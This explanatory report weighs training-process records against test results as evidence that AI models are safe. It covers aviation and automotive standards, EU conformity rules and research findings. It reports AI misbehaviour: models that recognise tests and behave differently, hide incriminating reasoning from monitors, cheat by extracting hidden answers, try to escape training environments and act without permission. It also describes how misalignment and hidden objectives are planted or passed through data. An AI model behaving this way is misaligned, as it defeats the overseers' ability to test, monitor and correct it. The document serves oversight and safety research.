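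A short calculation shows why the detector's results on its training data are such weak evidence. Suppose that a team considers *M* models and that one of them handles *n* independent cases without a failure. A model with a failure probability above *p* passes all *n* cases with a probability of at most exp(−*pn*), so the chance that any such model passes is at most *M* exp(−*pn*). Setting this to 5% gives, with 95% confidence,

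*p* ≤ ln(*M* / 0.05) / *n*.

If one model passes *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For a single detector that completes 3,000 approaches at new airports without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. If the team tried 20 detectors on the same approaches and kept one that passed, the limit doubles to 0.2%, so it matters that the team records every model it tried.

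Training is a search through the possible settings of the weights. With ten million weights of eight bits each, *M* is 2 to the power of 80 million. Even if the detector is right about all 30,000 training pictures, the formula gives an upper limit of about 1,800, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. Mathematicians have found tighter limits, but a fresh test set avoids the problem because the team finalizes the model before seeing the test results.

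Most of the records in the table are therefore backing evidence for a test. They show that the test pictures were new, the labels were right and the team tested the version it installed. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness, which are properties of the product. The records cannot make up for the missing trace. If the detector always fails in snow at dusk, a test of 3,000 ordinary approaches still has a 5% chance of missing the problem.

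*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full safety case for a component that recognises pedestrians for an emergency braking system. It shows that a team can complete the whole AMLAS process, which produces 34 items of evidence. The system ran only in a simulator and under a narrow set of conditions, so the case does not show how well the process predicts failures on real roads.

### Standards for aircraft and cars

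Aviation regulators are building similar steps into their rules. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, calls its approach learning assurance, which means planned work to find and correct errors in the learning process and to show that the model will perform well enough on unseen data. EASA published a formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (level 2), but not more autonomous systems. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring this general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

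Industry is writing a more detailed standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE, which develops European aviation standards, and SAE International, an engineering society, are working on it through a joint committee formed in 2019. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development. EUROCAE also plans a report, due in June 2027, on gaps in the standard for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

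The car industry already has a published document on AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued in December 2024. It adds to ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and to a second standard for systems that cause harm without malfunctioning, for example because a camera cannot recognise an unusual object. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard.

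These documents are too new for anyone to compare failures in models built according to them with failures in other models. The older software standards still lack such a comparison after decades of use. However, researchers can test part of the reasoning behind the new documents by repeating or altering a training process and seeing what happens to the model.

### The same process, repeated

When Zhao and colleagues tried to calculate the value of a company's track record, they imagined a development process as drawing programs from a pool. Training a model is almost literally such a draw. It usually starts with random weights and presents the data in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. A team can therefore run exactly the same process with a new seed and draw another model, which would be impossible with human programmers.

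In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. On the standard test, all the copies scored about 76%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On a stress test with pixelated pictures, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to more than two points. Training on the same data gave the classifiers nearly the same accuracy on ordinary pictures, but their behaviour on unusual ones depended partly on chance.

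A language experiment gave a more extreme result. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. The researchers then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. An auditor comparing the training records of the best and worst copies would have found no difference except the random seed.

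Later work suggests that training is more repeatable than this in other respects. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 language model training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. The runs generally developed in very similar ways, although a few were outliers. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and the study mainly tracked general measures of performance. A process can reliably produce models that have the same average ability but differ on rare inputs, and a safety case depends heavily on how a model handles those inputs.

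The runway team could use this variation by training ten detectors with different seeds and running the same stress tests on all of them. If the detectors agreed on wet runways but disagreed on snow at dusk, the team would know that its data had not determined how a detector behaves in snow at dusk. Recording the seed lets someone else reproduce the chosen detector, but does not make it a good one. Approval should therefore apply to a particular set of weights. If the company retrains the detector with the same data and a new seed, the result is a new product that needs its own tests.

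### Small changes in the data

Developers usually train a large language model first to predict huge amounts of text, which produces a base model, and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples. If the record of a fine-tuning stage shows a narrow purpose and a few thousand examples, an assessor might reasonably expect a narrow effect.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans, while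 the original model gave none. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

The control experiments are more troubling for anyone who relies on data checks. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code alone was not the cause. A model trained on the same insecure code also did not become hostile when the users in the training data had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. An analyser that looked only at the code would have given the same result for both insecure datasets, although only one produced a dangerous model.

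The team also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. This model often gave hostile answers to other questions when they contained the phrase, but almost never otherwise. A tester who did not know the phrase would probably have passed the model, but someone who read the training examples could have found the phrase. Reading the training data can therefore reveal a problem that tests miss, even if nobody could have predicted how far the problem would spread.

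The effect is also easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., OpenAI, 2025) reported that fine-tuning an affected model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its normal behaviour. This makes repair easier, but it also means that an assessor cannot ignore a training stage just because it was short. Records of the first 99% of training may provide little evidence of how the finished model behaves.

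A careful programmer could at least see that Betley and colleagues' examples were bad. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that data can pass on a trait without any visible sign of it. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

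"Subliminal Learning" repeated the experiment with a teacher that Betley's insecure-code method had made hostile, this time also removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the teacher's remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to about 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on numbers from a normal teacher.

The trait generally passed only between models that shared a base model. Numbers from a teacher built on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student built on GPT-4.1 nano but not one built on Qwen2.5, a model from another company. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason, which a simplified case makes clear. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights, and that a small amount of training has moved the teacher's weights by *d*. Let *J* be the matrix that shows how the outputs on some set of inputs change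 with the weights. The teacher's outputs on those inputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. When the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The part of this movement that lies along *d* is proportional to

*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|² ≥ 0.

This number cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or stays the same distance from it, whatever the inputs are about. A student that starts from different weights has a different matrix, so the number can be positive or negative. The argument covers a single small step and does not show how strong the effect will be in practice. The experiments used students trained only on the teacher's answers, but developers normally mix data from many sources, which may weaken the effect.

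The finding matters in practice because companies often train new models on text from older ones. Neither a filter nor a human reader would have found anything wrong with the numbers. Developers could have spotted the risk from a record of where the numbers came from, which would identify the teacher and show that both models had the same base. For this risk, process evidence is more informative than the data. But it helps only if developers kept the record and someone also tested the teacher.

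### When a training record supports a claim

Process evidence is more convincing for claims that a model lacks some piece of knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a small classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

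The filtered models did worse on questions about biological threats, but O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. When they tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about biological threats. Existing safeguards that developers add after the main training failed more than ten times sooner.

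The experiment's design makes it good evidence. The researchers trained other models the same way but without the filter, so they could attribute the difference to the filter. They also tested the finished models instead of assuming that the filter had worked. There is also a clear reason to expect the result. Further training can remove a model's refusal to explain how to make something dangerous, but someone has to supply any details the model never learned.

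The claim has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when a user included it in the request, so the filter offers little protection if the model can search the internet. A larger model might also work out some missing details from general biology, and an experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters cannot rule this out. The claim would also need checking again if developers later trained a filtered model on answers from an unfiltered one, especially if both models had the same starting weights.

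O'Brien and colleagues' claim that a model lacks certain knowledge is easier to support than the claim that a model will behave well. The knowledge has to come from somewhere, and a developer can search the sources for it. Good behaviour has to hold for every request the model may receive, and Betley and colleagues' control experiments show that training on the same code can lead to good or bad behaviour depending on why the user asked for it. A filtering record and a poor test score each give an assessor a reason to believe that the model lacks the knowledge. The record also helps to rule out the possibility that the model could have answered but the testers failed to elicit the answer. Tests of advanced models depend heavily on ruling this out.

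### Certifying the company

Many companies cannot offer their customers an experiment like this, but they can offer a certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001. This standard, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its work on AI. Auditors check, for example, that the organisation assesses the risks of its systems, assigns people to deal with them and corrects problems. The organisation must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls listed in an annex.

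The certificate covers the organisation's management system within a stated scope, not any particular model. A company can train a new model the day after the audit and keep the same certificate. If it follows its procedures, the new model will have a risk assessment and someone responsible for it. That is useful, but auditors could find no fault with the procedures at a company whose latest fine-tuning data contained Betley's 6,000 examples.

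Article 17 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as tools for choosing job applicants, to have a quality management system. European standards bodies normally prefer international standards and could have adopted ISO/IEC 42001, but the European Commission asked for a new standard because, as its *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* explains, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the Act. An international management standard lets an organisation set many of its own objectives, while the Act sets objectives for it, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

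CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *prEN 18286* (2025) defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. It notes that the general quality standard, ISO 9001, also covers customer expectations. The draft has chapters on verification, data management, changes to AI systems and monitoring after sale, so it calls for many of the records the runway team would keep. A company could use it to organise good evidence about a product, but the standard concerns the company's system for producing that evidence.

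Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that the standards bodies adopted the final version, EN 18286:2026, on 12 July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC wrote "This standard changes everything" in its announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

A provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities must treat it as meeting the matching requirements of the Act unless they can prove otherwise. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider can also carry out the conformity assessment itself.

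The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses. For EN 18286, these are the requirements of Article 17, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). Other articles require high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to have suitable data and human oversight. The Commission has requested standards for these too, but the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that all of them were still under development. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the rules now apply from December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Aircraft and cars are mostly outside this arrangement because the Act leaves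 similar requirements to the laws for those sectors.

General-purpose models, such as the large language models in the fine-tuning experiments, also have no harmonised standard, and the Commission had not asked for one by October 2026. Their developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

Suppose a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants follows EN 18286 in full. An authority must then presume that the company has adequate procedures for collecting data, testing the tool and handling complaints. This presumption does not show that the tool ranks applicants fairly, just as Poly Implant Prothèse's certified quality system did not show what was in its implants.

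Such a presumption can still be sensible policy. It gives small companies guidance, and without it each authority might demand different documents. But it makes the standard's content very important, and experts in private organisations write it. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to ensure that these organisations work more openly.

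An authority that suspects the ranking tool of unfairness will have to test it, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. The company's records could help the authority decide what to test first. If they show that only 3% of the training examples were applications from women for engineering jobs, it can start with engineering jobs.

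## Can test results for an advanced AI model be trusted without knowing how it was trained?

Training records can also change what a test result means. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a program that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin in a game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. It would pass any number of tests with the coin in that position. A tester who knew this would move the coin, and the program would probably fail.

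### Answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. A model reads a description of a bug and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. Developers widely used the scores to compare models until OpenAI's audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems in training.

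OpenAI first noticed that models might have seen the test problems in training when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original repair or details of the problem's wording. Google's model could do this when given only a problem's identification number.

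The audit also found faults in the tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently, and judged 59.4% of them seriously flawed, often because the tests rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score had already reached 80.9%. Near that limit, a higher score may come from remembering the problems rather than from better programming.

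Contamination can give models of different ability the same test score. Suppose a model passes every problem it has memorised. It scores 80% if it has memorised none of the test problems and can solve 80% of them, but it also scores 80% if it has memorised half and can solve only 60% of the rest.

OpenAI found the contamination without seeing its competitors' training data, so testing a model's behaviour can reveal some memorised answers, but it can't rule out memorisation, because a model that fails to recite an answer may still have learned from it. A developer who can search the training data can better estimate the extent of the contamination. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases. According to OpenAI, the best score on that benchmark's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it then audited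 SWE-bench Pro for flaws as well.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). In an experimental training run, the share of test cases in which the model mentioned being tested in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. When the researchers altered the reasoning directly, models took fewer covert actions if it included a statement that they were being tested, and more if it did not.

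Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and its behaviour otherwise stays the same. If its recognition rate rose from 2% to 20.6%, its measured rate of misbehaviour would fall by about 19%, although the model would be no safer in use. The true effect could be larger, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

In September 2026 OpenAI suggested that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits that would block further progress, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. To interpret a low rate, an assessor would need to know whether training had penalised the model for mentioning tests. If it had, the model might still recognise tests without saying so.

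### When cheating counts as success

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting faults in the test or using a forbidden method. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

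| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly, while counting it as success may credit the model with skills it doesn't have. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the resulting figures robust, but it still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied.

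Knowing how OpenAI trained the model could show whether training had rewarded similar shortcuts, and so whether to expect them in ordinary work. It would not make any of these figures the right one.

### Whether graders saw the reasoning

Many advanced models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitors, which are usually other models, check it for signs of cheating or deception. The usefulness of this evidence to an assessor depends on the graders, the programs that score a model's work during training. If a grader lowers the score because the reasoning includes a plan to cheat, the model may learn not to cheat, or it may only learn not to write the plan down.

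Suppose an assessor puts the chance that a model has a harmful aim at 10%, and monitors reading the model's reasoning would detect 80% of such aims if no grader had seen that reasoning during training. If the monitors find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If training has taught the model to leave harmful aims out of its reasoning, and monitors would detect only 20% of them, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the assessor needs to know what the graders saw.

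Developers have accidentally let graders see models' reasoning during training. OpenAI found that this had happened with some of its models, and asked Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to comment on its investigation. Anthropic made a similar error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error went unnoticed for a long time and affected three models.

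OpenAI's investigators found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that a measure of how well monitors could detect misbehaviour stayed fairly constant. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer writes that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra worry the error had caused him.

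The reviewer's remaining worry is about effects too small for these methods to detect. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts. If the model had mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader had penalized it each time, only about 15 attempts in a million would have been penalized for this. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Even that small share might have taught the model to stop mentioning the desire, because the training involved so many attempts. Redwood Research could not tell from public information, because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret. The reviewer thought this outcome unlikely, but said the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI was reporting selectively.

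OpenAI's September guidelines say that automated graders should not see a model's reasoning. Yet in the same month, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning, was less likely to include incriminating information, and sometimes avoided detection when testers told it to. In March, by contrast, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* had reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning only 0.3% of the time in long passages.

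OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitors. But the standard tests also showed a decline, according to the model's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

This makes another of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, but the flags would also have halved if it had misbehaved just as often and monitors had caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's. A real improvement is plausible, because OpenAI's monitors examine actions as well as reasoning and other tests also favoured Astra. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

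A model's design can also make its reasoning harder to read. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra used looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing text. Several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer read a model's reasoning.

METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported Sol's obvious cheating, partly because OpenAI avoided training against the chain of thought. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary pre-release test cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

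### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much such access helps. They trained a model to have a secret aim, then asked four teams to find it.

The aim concerned reward models, which developers use during training to predict how highly people would rate an answer. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. They trained a language model on made-up documents describing these flaws, then trained it to exploit most of them and hide that it was doing so. The model also began to exploit flaws it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high ratings from reward models, not just a list of habits.

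The teams knew that something might be wrong with the model but not what, and they had three days to investigate. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

The successful teams questioned the model, searched its training data and examined its internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which split that activity into features that people can often interpret. The training data was especially useful because it contained the invented documents about reward models.

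This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of access, but it is small. If one of the four teams was bound to fail and access made no difference, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. That team also lacked the model's weights, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the training data. The researchers had also planted the objective with documents that described it, whereas an aim that develops by accident from a badly chosen reward may not appear anywhere in the data.

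In follow-up work, researchers who already knew what the flaws were found that the model revealed information about them when it was made to write the user's side of a conversation. It had been trained to conceal the flaws only in its replies as an assistant. A team without training data could therefore have found strong clues, but only if it had thought of this method and had the access needed to use it.

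### Users who choose the inputs

Even if a model behaves honestly in tests, a test record with no failures can be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. By the usual formula, completing 54,000 independent tasks without a serious failure would support the claim that the model fails seriously in fewer than about one in 18,000 tasks. At ten million tasks a day, that could still mean more than 500 serious failures daily.

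The formula also assumes that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in ten million. A million random tests would have about a 90% chance of missing it. But if an attacker finds a request that works and posts it online, thousands of people can send it on purpose. Reactor shutdown software differs in this respect, because nobody designs the demands on it to defeat it. OpenAI checks new models against known attacks and has people search for new ones, but resisting a thousand known attacks does not establish how often unknown ones would succeed.

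Tests may also be too short. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways its tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and concluded that tests should match the range and length of real tasks. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious mistake at each step, it would make such a mistake in 0.2% of 20-step tests but in about 18% of 2,000-step tasks.

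Frequent updates make it harder to gather enough evidence about any one version. Less than a month after releasing Astra, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the new model was more deceptive and more likely to go ahead without permission. It would therefore have been wrong to assume that the update was no worse than Astra. However, OpenAI detected the decline through testing, which is a point in favour of product evidence.

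### Who checks the developers

Developers have far more training records and test results than people can read, so they use models to check models. OpenAI's monitors escalate suspicious activity to automated investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company expects models to do most of its security work soon. Using models this way makes thorough checking possible, but a model and its checker may share blind spots if the same company trained both on similar data.

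Outsiders face the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit investigated, but had only six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

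METR and Redwood also tried closer access at OpenAI, each sending one researcher to examine its monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

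In September, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on the terms described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
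|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed. |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
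| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. |

Apollo's assessment combines process and product evidence. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first claim needs process evidence, and Apollo will see relevant training data and records of interventions. If Apollo found that training had rewarded subversion, good test results would be much less reassuring.

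Critics say the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to interview staff. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

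As thezvi observes, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Checking this is the basic job of a process auditor in other industries. The assessors could find serious problems in the models and still not notice that the company had stopped following one of its rules.

Confidentiality also limits what the public can learn. METR tested Sol under an agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR says OpenAI did not make it change any conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Apollo will be able to explain how any redactions affect its findings, so readers will at least know if something is missing.

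Governments have begun to regulate these checks. Illinois has an AI audit law, and California has a registry of auditors. The value of a compulsory audit depends on whether the auditor can see the training records. A registry can identify auditors without showing that they are competent.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for both kinds of evidence. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to report how they trained their most capable models, what their evaluations found, and why they consider the risk acceptable. They also agree to give evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's reasoning and relevant training data, and to use independent evaluators except in certain cases. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the code and a California law, applies to released models but only in some cases to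 those the company uses internally, and several of the incidents in 2026 happened before release.

### Safety cases for training runs

Because models can cause harm before release, OpenAI has proposed examining the evidence earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on them. Ideally, these would be full safety cases.

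The Indian Express lists measures to discourage misbehaviour, contain the model and monitor it, including tamper-proof records of what agents do. Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody responded to a serious alarm in time, training would stop automatically. Developers would also record where they had used a misaligned model to produce data or grade other models, so they could undo its influence. These records could help with traits that pass invisibly from a teacher model to a student.

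A developer has to make such a case before the finished model exists. It can test earlier versions, but training may change their behaviour, so the case has to depend partly on the training methods and partly on whether the surrounding system could contain a badly behaved model. The developer can test the containment directly. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company's strongest models continually try to escape from the training environment. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or release.

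The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, and the managers who hold a veto are employed by the company that wants the model. A case for continuing a training run also would not by itself justify releasing the model. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Some researchers question the safety cases that AI developers have drawn up so far, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for rethinking their foundations.

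Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised a more practical objection in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025). He doubted that companies could produce rigorous cases in time, or would accept the delay required. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company will sometimes accept delay, though it has complained of the burden. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that cautious developers do not lose ground to rivals. OpenAI proposed that the first shared threshold be whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.
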